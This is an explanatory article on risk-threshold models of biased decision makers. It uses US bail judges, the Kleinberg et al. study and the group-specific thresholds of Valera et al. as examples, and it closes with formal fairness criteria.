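# Modelling biased human decision makers with risk thresholds that differ by group

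## Decisions that rest on a prediction

A risk-threshold model describes a decision maker who estimates the probability of a bad outcome and takes a burdensome action, such as jailing a defendant or refusing a loan, whenever that probability reaches a certain level, called the threshold. Economists and computer scientists use the model to define one kind of bias precisely, as applying different thresholds to different groups of people. For example, a biased judge might jail black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants. The computer scientists Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez stated the model in this form in 2018, with American bail judges in mind.

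### What a bail judge decides

Police in the United States arrest more than 10 million people a year. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and the wait can last months. At midyear 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 450,700 unconvicted people in American jails, 68 percent of all inmates.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the bail hearing as a narrow task. The decision rests on whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or, in most states, be arrested for something new. The judge does not rule on guilt or choose a punishment. The judge sees the current charges and the criminal record, and in some places court staff also interview defendants about their jobs and living arrangements. New York City judges received a recommendation from a six-item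 checklist, with items such as whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and someone who would come to court in support. The judge also sees the defendant in person, usually in the clothes he wore at arrest.

The judge can release the defendant, set an amount he must pay to be released, or order him detained. Money bail complicates the decision a little, because the judge must predict what the defendant can afford as well as what he will do. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the decision as binary, release or not, and threshold models generally do the same. A defendant who stays in jail because he cannot raise the money counts as detained.

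The rules on what a judge may consider vary by jurisdiction. Federal courts follow the U.S. Code's *Release or detention of a defendant pending trial*, which lists four possible orders, from release on a promise to return up to detention. Since the Bail Reform Act of 1984, federal judges may detain a person charged with certain serious felonies as a danger to others, not only as a flight risk. The government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no release condition "will reasonably assure" the safety of others. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987, available on FindLaw). Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial a limited exception, but he saw "nothing inherently unattainable" in predicting future crime. Justice Marshall dissented, objecting that the Act let a court jail a legally innocent person over crimes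 that person might commit later.

New York, by contrast, was one of a handful of states that told judges to consider only the risk of flight when Kleinberg and colleagues studied it. The rule is still in dispute there. *Blakeman touts 'dangerousness standard' in setting bail, claiming crime is up* (Fanelli, 2026) reports that the Republican candidate for governor was campaigning for a "dangerousness standard" in August 2026. In 2023 Illinois became the first state to abolish money bail altogether, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026).

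Congress did not attach a number to "reasonably assure", so a judge who follows the federal statute exactly must still decide how much risk is too much, and two conscientious judges can decide differently.

### Risk, cost and the threshold

The outcome *Y* is 1 if the defendant would fail to appear after release and 0 otherwise. Let *x* be everything the judge can see. The defendant's risk is *r*(*x*) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *x*), the share of people with the same *x* who would fail to appear. The decision *d* is 1 for detention and 0 for release.

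The same defendant can be high risk or low risk depending on which outcome is predicted. In the New York City records that Kleinberg and colleagues used, 15.2 percent of released defendants missed a court date, 25.8 percent were re-arrested before their case ended, and 3.7 percent were re-arrested for a violent crime. Arrest is also an imperfect record of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor offences such as drug use. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of re-arrest can therefore overstate how much crime black defendants would commit.

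Why should a judge use a threshold at all? Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, derive it from costs. Suppose that detaining one person costs *c*, measured in units of crime prevented, with *c* between 0 and 1. (In New York the unit would be a missed court date.) If the judge detains someone who would have offended, society gains 1 and pays *c*. If the judge detains someone who would not have offended, society pays *c* and gets nothing. The net benefit of a decision is

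*dY* − *dc*

The judge does not know *Y*, only how likely it is. Averaged over people with features *x*, the net benefit becomes

*d* × (*r*(*x*) − *c*)

Releasing a defendant adds zero to the total, while detaining one adds a positive number if risk exceeds *c* and a negative number if risk is below *c*. Each defendant adds a separate term, so the judge maximizes the total by detaining exactly those whose risk is at least *c*. When *r*(*x*) = *c*, the two choices are equally good, and the convention here is to detain. A lower threshold is therefore more severe.

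Take *c* = 0.25, so that preventing one crime is worth four detentions. Jailing 100 people who each have a risk of 0.10 prevents about 10 crimes but does as much harm as 25. Jailing 100 people who each have a risk of 0.40 prevents about 40 crimes and does the same harm. A judge who cares more about liberty will set *c* higher and release more people. Data alone can't determine which value of *c* is right, because the choice is a value judgment. Some of the harm can be measured. Kleinberg and colleagues put the cost of a jail place at around $30,000 a year and the average stay in New York City at about two months, or about $5,000 per detained defendant. That sum leaves out the lost freedom, the strain on families, the lower earnings afterwards and the higher chance of conviction.

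Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that this derivation simplifies by treating all crimes as equally serious and detention as equally harmful to everyone. They say that relaxing either assumption would not change the formal results much, but it does make a threshold harder to interpret. A judge who thinks jail does more harm to defendants with small children will require a higher risk before detaining them. If one group has a larger share of such parents, its average threshold will be higher even if the judge is hostile to no one. The formula also leaves out long-run effects, such as what mass detention does to a neighbourhood.

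### Why a gap in detention rates is weak evidence

According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the jail incarceration rate in 2024 was 566 per 100,000 residents for black Americans and 149 for white Americans. This gap does not prove that judges hold black defendants to a harsher standard, partly because the figures include convicted people and depend on whom the police arrest. Even among defendants who appear before the same judge, detention rates can differ by group when the judge applies the same risk threshold to everyone.

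Consider two invented groups of 100 defendants each.

| Risk of failing to appear | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 60 people | 40 people |
| 20 percent | 20 people | 20 people |
| 30 percent | 20 people | 40 people |

Average risk is 16 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. A judge who detains everyone at or above 25 percent will jail 20 people from group A and 40 from group B. The detention rate is twice as high in group B, although the judge applies the same threshold to both groups. The gap depends on how many people in each group are at or above the threshold, and a modest difference in average risk can accompany a large difference in that number.

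Detention rates can also be equal when the thresholds differ. Suppose another judge detains members of group A whose risk is at least 15 percent and members of group B whose risk is at least 25 percent. This judge jails 40 people from each group, so the detention rates match, but the 20 people in group A with a risk of 20 percent are in jail while the 20 people in group B with the same risk are at home. Someone who compared only detention rates would wrongly conclude that the first judge was biased and the second was not.

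A legislature could deliberately cause risk thresholds to differ by group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if the law requires equal detention rates across groups, the rule that prevents the most crime, net of detention costs, will generally need a separate threshold for each group. Unequal thresholds therefore don't necessarily indicate prejudice, whether or not they are fair.

Comparing how released defendants behaved does not easily show whether a judge uses different thresholds either. The first judge applies a single threshold, yet 12.5 percent of those released from group A fail to appear, compared with 13.3 percent of those released from group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this problem, which is usually called infra-marginality. The rates are averages over everyone released, not only the people right at the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the threshold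 is the same.

### Tastes, accurate beliefs and false ones

Economists have long distinguished between different reasons for treating two groups differently. The Chicago Booth article *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* traces the distinction to Gary Becker, who began to study the racial wage gap in the 1950s. Becker described discrimination as a taste, where an employer dislikes a group and will give up profit to avoid it. In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow independently described statistical discrimination, where the employer dislikes no one but uses group membership as a convenient clue to something he cannot observe. An employer who passes over a young woman because he prefers to work with men acts on taste, while one who does so because he expects her to leave and start a family discriminates statistically.

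Taste-based and statistical discrimination enter a bail judge's decision at different steps. Taste-based discrimination means treating a group worse at equal estimated risk, which amounts to a lower threshold for detaining its members. Statistical discrimination happens earlier, when the judge estimates risk. Women typically commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, so a forecast that ignores gender will overstate the risk that women pose. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. A judge using these tools might jail a man and release a woman with the same record while applying the same threshold to both.

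That is accurate statistical discrimination, which the economists Bohren, Haggag, Imas and Pope distinguish from the inaccurate kind, where the belief about the group is false. They reviewed three decades of economic research and concluded that researchers may have mistaken false beliefs for dislike. With the numbers in the table, a judge with a single threshold of 25 percent who wrongly adds ten points to the risk of everyone in group B would treat people at 20 percent as if they were at 30 percent, and would jail 60 members of group B in all. A judge who reads every risk correctly but holds group B to a threshold of 15 percent would jail the same 60, so nobody could distinguish the two judges using even a complete record of decisions and outcomes.

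The difference still matters in practice, because correct information might correct the first judge's bias but would do nothing about the second's. A model in which all judges share the same, correct risk estimate excludes the first judge and puts all the bias in the threshold. Becker might not have objected, since Corbett-Davies and Goel note that his original notion of taste also covered an employer who is merely ignorant of workers' "true efficiency". Some later economists narrowed the notion to intentional bias.

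Under American constitutional law, courts instead ask about purpose, and they are suspicious of any government decision that explicitly uses race, even to predict risk. A judge who uses race as an accurate predictor of risk, which economists call statistical discrimination, could therefore still break the law.

These categories all concern one person at one moment. But bias from earlier stages can reach a judge through the case file, for instance as a longer arrest record. Bohren, Hull and Imas showed this in a hiring experiment with about 800 participants, in which some played recruiters and passed their assessments to others who played hiring managers. The managers offered men 94 percent more than women, although men and women had performed equally well. Controlling for the bias in the recruiters' assessments reduced the gap to 41 percent. A threshold measured at the managers' stage would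 capture only this smaller gap.

### Missing outcomes and the luck of the courtroom

Court records are an incomplete source for estimating thresholds because they contain an outcome only for defendants whom a judge released. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this difficulty its name ("label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome). In New York City, judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, so more than a quarter have no recorded outcome. Inferring the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files is risky, because the judge may have jailed the others for a reason that the files omit, such as how they behaved in the courtroom. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out the same problem in lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it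 grants the loan.

Court scheduling offers a partial way around this. In New York City, a case goes more or less to whichever judge is working when it comes up. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment because cases reach judges in a way unrelated to what is in them, though without an actual lottery. Kleinberg and colleagues compared cases from the same borough, courthouse, weekday and year, and found no apparent link between a judge's leniency (how often the judge releases defendants) and the defendants' recorded characteristics. They could not check unrecorded characteristics, so for those the case for quasi-random assignment depends on how the courts draw up their rosters.

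If the assignment is as good as random, judges' caseloads are alike, and differences in release rates come from the judges. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 800 people, of whom 120 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 fail to appear. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, the extra 100 people account for the extra 36 failures, so their average risk is 36 percent. One could not estimate this from the strict judge's records alone. The assumption about whom the lenient judge would release is strong, because it fails if the two judges disagree about who is dangerous. The method also cannot estimate the risk of the 200 people whom even the lenient judge jails. Random assignment makes judges' caseloads comparable, but black and white defendants before the same judge can still differ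 in risk, just as groups A and B do.

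## What Kleinberg and colleagues assumed and found about judges

Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to know whether a computer forecast could improve on bail judges' decisions. To make the comparison, they had to specify how a judge gets from a forecast to a decision, and they chose a threshold rule. They released the study as a working paper in 2017 and published it in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018.

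### The release rule

In the working paper, a judge releases a defendant when

*h*(*x*, *z*) < *h*∗

*x* stands for the features in court records, such as the current charge and earlier missed court dates. *z* stands for everything the judge sees that the records omit, such as how the defendant behaves in the courtroom. The function *h* estimates risk from both, and *h*∗ is the threshold. In their cost derivation, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used *x* for everything the judge could see, which is split here into *x* and *z*. In the 2018 model that this study inspired, Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez instead use *z* for the defendant's sensitive group.

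The estimate *h* in this rule is the judge's own and need not equal the true risk *r*. When Kleinberg and colleagues compare a lenient judge with a strict one, they give each a separate function *h* and a separate threshold. In the working paper, they don't derive the threshold *h*∗ from a formula for costs and benefits, and note only that a judge who thinks jail is very costly would set it higher.

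Court records show the decision but not *h* or *h*∗. If a judge releases a man who has a 60 percent chance of missing his court date, the judge may have greatly underestimated the risk, or may have estimated it correctly and accepted it. Most of the study is an attempt to distinguish these explanations.

### Forecasts for 758,027 defendants

The data cover 1,460,462 arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Many cases never reached a release decision because the police sent the person home with a ticket to appear later or the court disposed of the case at the first hearing. That left 758,027 defendants. The researchers set aside 203,338 of these cases for a final check, so that they could not tune their methods to them. They built the algorithm on four-fifths of the other 554,689 and measured its performance on the remaining fifth.

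The algorithm consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions (has this defendant missed a court date before?) and attaches a forecast to each final group. Boosting adds many small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The algorithm uses about fifty recorded variables to predict each defendant's risk *m*(*x*) of failing to appear. Age is the only demographic variable among them. The training data included only released defendants.

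Given one released defendant who missed court and one who did not, the algorithm assigns the higher risk to the one who missed court about 71 percent of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to know how well judges sort defendants by risk, so they put little weight on this figure. Even a weak forecast could improve on judges who released people at random, and an excellent one could add nothing if judges already sorted defendants perfectly.

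### The risky defendants whom judges released

Judges released more than 90 percent of defendants at the low end of predicted risk. The release rate fell as predicted risk rose, but the fall levelled off at the top. Judges released 48.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, whose average predicted risk was 62.6 percent.

The outcomes suggest that the judges could not tell which members of this group were safe to release. Of those they released, 56.3 percent failed to appear in court, and police re-arrested 62.7 percent before their cases ended, 4.8 percent for murder, rape or robbery. Over the whole range of risk, released defendants behaved almost exactly as the algorithm had forecast.

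Differences in thresholds between judges are another possible explanation. If all judges used one threshold and estimated risk as the algorithm does, they would release everyone below the threshold and jail everyone above it. If their thresholds differed, the release rate would fall gradually as risk rose, because some judges would release a defendant of middling risk and others would jail the same defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues respond in a footnote that, to produce the pattern in the data, some judges would have to release almost everyone and others almost no one, and that judges do not vary that much.

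In the working paper, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants and the strictest fifth about 61 percent. (*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021), by two members of the team, cites the published article for a slightly wider gap of nearly 25 points.) If even the lenient judges had ranked defendants as the algorithm does, they would have jailed the riskiest 17 percent and released practically nobody in the riskiest 1 percent.

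The footnote covers thresholds that differ between judges, but not a judge who applies different thresholds to two groups. Such a judge would also free some people and jail others at the same predicted risk. But group thresholds could explain a release rate of 48.5 percent only if judges set a threshold above roughly 60 percent for a group that made up about half of the riskiest defendants. They would then release nearly everyone in that group. Moderate differences in thresholds by race could well exist in these courts, but they could not explain this result on their own.

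### A high threshold or a poor ranking

A judge might still knowingly free high-risk defendants because they strongly dislike jailing people who have not been convicted. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges. They took the 577 combinations of courthouse, month and weekday in which at least five judges had sat. Each combination had 909 cases and about 13 judges on average. They then sorted the judges in each combination into fifths by leniency.

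If the stricter judges differ from the lenient ones only in having a lower threshold *h*∗, they should jail everyone the lenient judges jail, plus the riskiest of the people the lenient judges release. However much or little they dislike jail, they should not jail a low-risk defendant while releasing a high-risk one. Checking where the additional detainees fall in the distribution of predicted risk therefore tests whether stricter judges simply apply a lower threshold.

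The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed a share of defendants 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth did. All of these additional defendants could have come from the riskiest 12.0 percent, because the most lenient judges had released just over half of that group. Only 33.2 percent of them did. The rest had lower predicted risk, and the judges jailed them while releasing riskier defendants. The three stricter fifths showed much the same pattern.

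The next table shows what this cost. All changes are relative to the most lenient fifth of judges.

| | Second most lenient fifth | Average of the four stricter fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Additional defendants jailed | 6.6 points | 13.0 points |
| Fall in failures to appear | 9.9 percent | 18.7 percent |
| Additional jailing needed for the same fall, in order of predicted risk | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |
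| Fall from the same additional jailing, in order of predicted risk | 20.1 percent | 32.9 percent |

The comparison assumes that, among defendants with the same predicted risk, those whom lenient judges release are as risky, on average, as those whom strict judges release. This assumption would fail if, for example, the lenient judges noticed gang tattoos, which the files don't mention, and jailed the young men who had them. The young men they released would then be safer than their files suggested. The simulated decisions in the table start from the lenient judges' choices and add detentions in order of predicted risk, so the algorithm would get credit for what the judges noticed.

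Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they trained another algorithm on only the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. If those judges were unusually perceptive, the algorithm would underestimate the risk of people whom stricter judges had released, but its forecasts matched the outcomes across the whole range of risk. Second, they compared each judge's decisions across courthouses and months, because the same judge released more people in some than in others. A judge who uses unrecorded information well should release more people when those people are safer than their records indicate. The defendants whom judges released when they were more lenient were no safer than predicted.

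These checks make it unlikely that the lenient judges had a special skill. They can't rule out that all judges share some skill at spotting the worst risks, because nobody observes how the people whom every judge jails would have behaved if released. But such a skill would not justify the stricter judges' additional detentions, which prevented only about half as many failures as detaining people in order of predicted risk would have.

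### Accuracy and agreement are separate questions

A shared risk estimate here means one that is the same for all judges and correct. An estimate could have one property without the other, and the New York evidence bears on the two quite differently.

This finding is strong evidence against the assumption that judges assess risk accurately. The algorithm uses only recorded features, so its forecast is not the true risk, and a perfectly accurate judge would sometimes depart from its ranking because of something seen in the courtroom. But those departures would improve the results, and the stricter judges' departures made them worse.

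The evidence on whether judges agree with each other is more favourable, but there is much less of it. At no level of predicted risk did a stricter fifth of judges release more people than a more lenient fifth. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude in the working paper that judges "do not seem to disagree much with each other" about how to rank defendants by their recorded features. That is a generous reading, because stricter judges who chose their additional detainees at random would also jail more people at every level of risk. Each fifth also averages over many judges, so sharp disagreements between individual judges, about drug defendants for example, could cancel out. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, their test for mis-ranking does not need judges to agree.

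If judges do share a ranking of defendants, it is a flawed one. When two judges make the same mistaken estimates, the one who jails more people must still have the lower threshold, but it is harder to say what level of true risk that threshold represents. Kleinberg and colleagues attached rough numbers to thresholds when they simulated a system that would warn judges about risky releases. At each level of strictness, they took the 25th percentile of predicted risk among the marginal defendants, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. This gave 39.7 percent for the second most lenient fifth of judges, falling to 30.7 percent for the strictest. A threshold model would predict that order. However, the levels are on the algorithm's scale, and a defendant whom the algorithm put at 15 percent may have seemed like a 40 percent risk to the judge.

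Researchers can also ask judges what risk they see. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study by Gottfredson, who had judges in Essex County, New Jersey, write down their predictions for 960 defendants at sentencing in 1977 and 1978. The correlation between these predictions and whether the defendants had reoffended 20 years later was only about 0.2. Sentencing is a different decision from bail, and 20 years is a long time to forecast, but the written predictions at least show *h* directly.

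### Noise in the judges' decisions

Judges rank defendants poorly even though they can see everything the algorithm sees and more. To find out why, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another algorithm, which they called the predicted judge, to forecast the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behaviour. It uses only recorded features and no information about who failed to appear, so it reproduces what judges typically do with a given kind of file. When a real judge departs from it, the cause is something outside the file.

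Economists often assume that judges also act on useful private information. If so, real judges should do better than a model that predicts their decisions without that information, but they did worse. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and reduced failures to appear by 9.9 percent. Jailing defendants in the order in which judges usually jail them would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 4.7 points, or a 13.4 percent reduction with the same 6.6 points. Making judges consistent with their own habits would deliver roughly half of the improvement available from the algorithm's risk forecasts.

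An average of many judges may outperform any one of them just because individual errors cancel out. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore built separate models for judges with at least 5,000 cases, each trained on one judge's decisions alone. These single-judge models also outperformed the actual decisions. On average, whatever the judges took from the courtroom made their decisions worse. The researchers suggest that a vivid impression, such as whether a defendant makes eye contact, may distract judges from duller but more informative facts like his record, but they have no courtroom data to check this. The unrecorded influence may also have nothing to do with the defendant. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite Eren and Mocan, who found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after upset losses by the state university's football team.

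Judges were least consistent with high-risk defendants. They treated low-risk defendants much alike, but among high-risk defendants, they usually jailed people with some kinds of files and usually released people with others. This surprised the researchers, who had read that school principals can identify their best and worst teachers and struggle mainly with those in the middle.

In a threshold model, noise in a judge's risk estimates can put two defendants with the same true risk on opposite sides of the threshold, even if the judge applies the same threshold to everyone. An analyst who assumes that the estimates are correct may mistake some of this noise for a difference in standards. Systematic errors are distinct from noise, and Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of judges in New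 York City make them.

### Whether judges were aiming at something else

All of this assumes that judges were trying to predict only failure to appear. If they set a higher risk threshold for defendants with small children, for instance, that would look like mis-ranking in these data. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, where an algorithm can seem better than a person because it optimizes for only one of the person's goals.

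Some New York judges may have weighed the danger to the public, even if the law told them not to, and this alternative is the easiest to check. The defendants most likely to miss court were also far more likely than average to be re-arrested, including for violence. In a simulation that kept the release rate the same but detained the defendants with the highest predicted risk of failing to appear, re-arrests fell by 11.1 percent and re-arrests for violent crimes by 15 percent. Even judges who were trying to protect the public would therefore have done better by detaining people on this basis.

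Some releases of high-risk defendants could also reflect mistakes about money rather than risk, because a judge might intend to jail a defendant but set bail that he unexpectedly manages to pay. To exclude such cases, the researchers looked only at people whom judges had released without asking for any money. The riskiest 1 percent of these failed to appear 59.2 percent of the time, so the judges had not simply misjudged what people could afford. Full jails did not explain the results either, because the results barely changed when the simulated rule had to keep to the release rate of each three-month period.

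Family and employment are harder to check, because the New York data do not record them. Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which a randomly chosen half of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on statistical forecasts. The judges with guidelines changed their decisions to fit the recommendations more often. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already balancing all their goals well would have ignored the advice. This is weak support, since judges may follow guidelines because they are official, or because they protect them from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Some mis-ranking may still reflect sympathy for particular defendants, although that sympathy would also have to make the predicted judge look better than the real one.

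### How much better a ranking could do

The researchers then simulated a rule that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases the safest first. They had to guess how defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released, so they assigned them the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. At the judges' own release rate, the rule would reduce failures to appear by 24.7 percent. If the number of failures were instead held at its existing level, the share of defendants in jail could fall from 26.4 to 15.4 percent. The rule also outperformed each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads.

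The guesses have a limited effect on the results because most of the improvement comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose behaviour is known. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the lenient judges had jailed would have failed to appear. More than half of the reduction in failures remained, as did 44 percent of the reduction in jailing.

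They repeated as much of the study as they could with data on 151,461 felony defendants arrested in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Here the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would either miss court or be re-arrested. Judges released 52.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent, and 76.6 percent of those released missed court or were re-arrested. The simulated rule reduced such outcomes by 18.8 percent at the same release rate, and the predicted judge again did better than real judges. The national data do not identify individual judges, so the comparison of lenient and strict judges, which is the best evidence that judges mis-rank defendants, comes only from New York.

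These simulations assume that judges would follow every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues did not propose replacing judges, and they say that only a trial could show the actual effect.

### Race in the study

An algorithm that isn't given race as an input can still widen racial gaps, because criminal records and other inputs are correlated with race. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked how their rule would change the racial make-up of the jail population. Black and Hispanic people were 82 percent of the defendants in the sample and 88.9 percent of those whom judges jailed. Under the unconstrained rule they would be 90.1 percent of those jailed, with slightly more black and slightly fewer Hispanic detainees. The researchers consider the difference between the rule and the judges small given the size of the test sample.

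They then tested constrained versions of the rule. In one, they ranked white, black and Hispanic defendants separately and stopped detaining black and Hispanic defendants once the rule had jailed as many from each group as the judges had. The rule kept almost all of its reduction in failures to appear, because the constraint mostly swaps people near the cut-off, whose predicted risks are similar. In another version, each minority group's share of the jail population could not exceed its share of all defendants. This version reduced both the minority share of the jail population and the number of failures to appear, compared with the judges.

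Stopping at a different point in each group's ranking amounts to using a different risk cut-off for each race. Kleinberg and colleagues imposed these cut-offs on the algorithm to reach a chosen racial make-up. They did not estimate whether any judge detained black defendants at a lower risk than white ones. They compared lenient judges with strict ones, pooling defendants of all races. Finding group-dependent thresholds would require estimating, separately for each race, how risky defendants were at the point where a judge switched from release to jail.

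In November 2019, New York courts began using a new tool that recommends which defendants to release, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan, whose research centre helped build it. The old tool had recommended release for 32 percent of black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9 percent and 83.5 percent. Judges who received these nearly equal recommendations still released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than black defendants. They may have held black defendants to a lower risk threshold, overestimated their risk, or responded to something that the tool left out.

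## A separate threshold for each judge and group

A model of a judge who jails black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants needs a separate threshold for each group. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) builds such a model by modifying the release rule of Kleinberg and colleagues. In the modified rule, every judge uses the true risk instead of a private estimate, and each judge's threshold can differ by group.

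### The rule and its symbols

Judge *v* detains a person with features *x* from group *z* when

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *z*) ≥ *θ*(*v*, *z*)

and otherwise releases the person.

The left side is the defendant's risk. *Y* and *x* mean the same as in the cost formula, except that the outcome here is reoffending instead of a missed court date. The sensitive group is *z*, with 0 for white and 1 for black in the example that Valera and colleagues use. On the right side, *θ* (theta) is the threshold, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the judge and the defendant's group. A court with 20 judges and two groups therefore has 40 thresholds.

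The threshold is the risk at which detention starts, so a higher threshold is more lenient. A judge who is more lenient towards white defendants has *θ*(*v*, 0) > *θ*(*v*, 1). Valera and colleagues also apply the rule to academics who accept or reject papers, where a higher threshold is harsher because the decision is a benefit.

Their own experiment shows how confusing this can be. A decision of 1 means jail in the theory but release in the experiment, which uses court records from Florida. The judges described as biased have a threshold for black defendants 1.2 times their threshold for white defendants. Under the detention rule above, this would make them more lenient toward black defendants. They are harsher only if the threshold applies to the chance that a person will stay out of trouble. The records did not identify the judges, so the researchers invented some and gave half of them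 this gap, which means the figure of 1.2 is not an estimate of anyone's bias.

Group membership appears on both sides of the rule. It can help predict the outcome on the left side, as gender does in Wisconsin's risk tools, and it changes how much risk the judge will accept on the right. A gap between a judge's thresholds is therefore a difference in treatment that remains after the judge has used all predictive information, including group membership.

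### What a gap of ten points costs

Suppose a judge detains white defendants whose risk is at least 0.40 and black defendants whose risk is at least 0.30. If a white man and a black man each have a risk of 0.35, the judge releases the white man and jails the black man. The judge treats the two groups differently only when the risk is between 0.30 and 0.40, so the number of people the gap between the thresholds affects depends on how many black defendants fall in that range.

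We can use the earlier formula to calculate how much the gap reduces the total benefit. In that formula, detaining a person of risk *r* adds *r* − *c* to the total benefit, where *c* is the cost of one detention. Let *c* be 0.40, which makes the judge's threshold for white defendants the best one. Suppose also that every level of risk from 0 to 1 is equally common in both groups. (Most real defendants have a lower risk than this implies, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The judge then detains 60 percent of white defendants and 70 percent of black defendants.

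Out of 1,000 black defendants, the lower threshold puts an extra 100 in jail, with an average risk of 0.35. Jailing them prevents 35 offences but does as much harm as 40. The net loss is 5 per 1,000 black defendants, or 0.005 each. In general, the loss per defendant is the integral of *c* − *r* from *θ* to *c*, which comes to

(*c* − *θ*)² / 2

If the judge lowered the threshold for black defendants to 0.20, they would jail 200 extra people with an average risk of 0.30. This would prevent 60 offences at a cost of 80, a loss of 0.02 per black defendant. Doubling the gap quadruples the loss, because it doubles both the number of people wrongly jailed and their average distance below *c*. When some levels of risk are more common than others, the exact figures change, but for small gaps the loss still grows roughly with the square of the gap.

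By this measure, a small gap matters little. The best rule would yield a benefit of 0.18 per defendant in this example, and the ten-point gap reduces that by less than 3 percent for black defendants. But the calculation only subtracts harm from crime prevented and does not count unequal treatment as a harm in itself. A judge who set the threshold for black defendants at 0.50 would lose the same 0.005, this time by releasing people who should be in jail. Anyone who thinks it wrong to jail one of two equally dangerous men because of his race will object to the gap however small the loss.

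### Severity, the gap and the distance from *c*

Using two thresholds per judge separates three easily confused quantities: the judge's general severity, the gap between the two thresholds, and the distance of each threshold from *c*. The table compares three invented judges, again with *c* at 0.40 and risk spread evenly.

| Judge | White threshold | Black threshold | Average threshold | Gap | Loss per white defendant | Loss per black defendant |
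|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Baker | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clark | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |

Baker has the same threshold for both groups and would pass any audit for racial bias. But Baker jails 80 percent of all defendants, and the loss per black defendant is four times as large as under Adams, who would fail the audit. Adams would release a black defendant with a risk of 0.25, while Baker would jail the same defendant. Clark is too lenient with white defendants and too harsh with black defendants by the same amount, so the average threshold is exactly right and an analyst who pooled the two groups would not notice either error.

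If the two groups are the same size, the average loss per defendant is

½ [ (*m* − *c*)² + (*g*/2)² ]

where *m* is the judge's average threshold and *g* is the gap. For Adams, the two terms are equal. For Baker the whole loss comes from general severity, and for Clark it all comes from the gap.

Measuring the gap does not require knowing *c*. Two people who disagree about how much harm jail does can still agree that Adams's thresholds are ten points apart, but they would have to settle that disagreement before they could agree on whether Baker is too harsh.

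### Fairness rules that take the same form

Valera and colleagues use the threshold *θ* to represent judges' "biases (or preferences)" towards groups. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a legislature that wanted equal detention rates across groups would generally need a different threshold for each group. They also worked out the best rule under two other definitions of fairness.

Researchers call equal detention rates statistical parity or demographic parity. Under this requirement, a court does best by jailing the riskiest people in each group until it reaches the chosen rate, which usually means a different risk threshold for each group. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the judge who jailed 40 people from each group, with thresholds of 15 and 25 percent, followed this rule.

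Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, meaning that among people who would not have reoffended, the same share must go to jail in each group. Any rule that meets this requirement without using a risk threshold within each group can be improved. In at least one group, such a rule jails some low-risk people and releases some higher-risk people. The court could instead release some of those low-risk people and jail some of the higher-risk ones. Most low-risk people would not have reoffended, so releasing them lowers the false positive rate more than jailing the same number of high-risk people raises it. The court can therefore jail more high-risk people than it releases low-risk ones and keep the rate unchanged, which prevents more crime.

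Conditional statistical parity requires equal detention rates across groups only among people who share a legally legitimate characteristic, such as the same number of prior convictions. The best rule then has a separate threshold for each combination of group and number of prior convictions.

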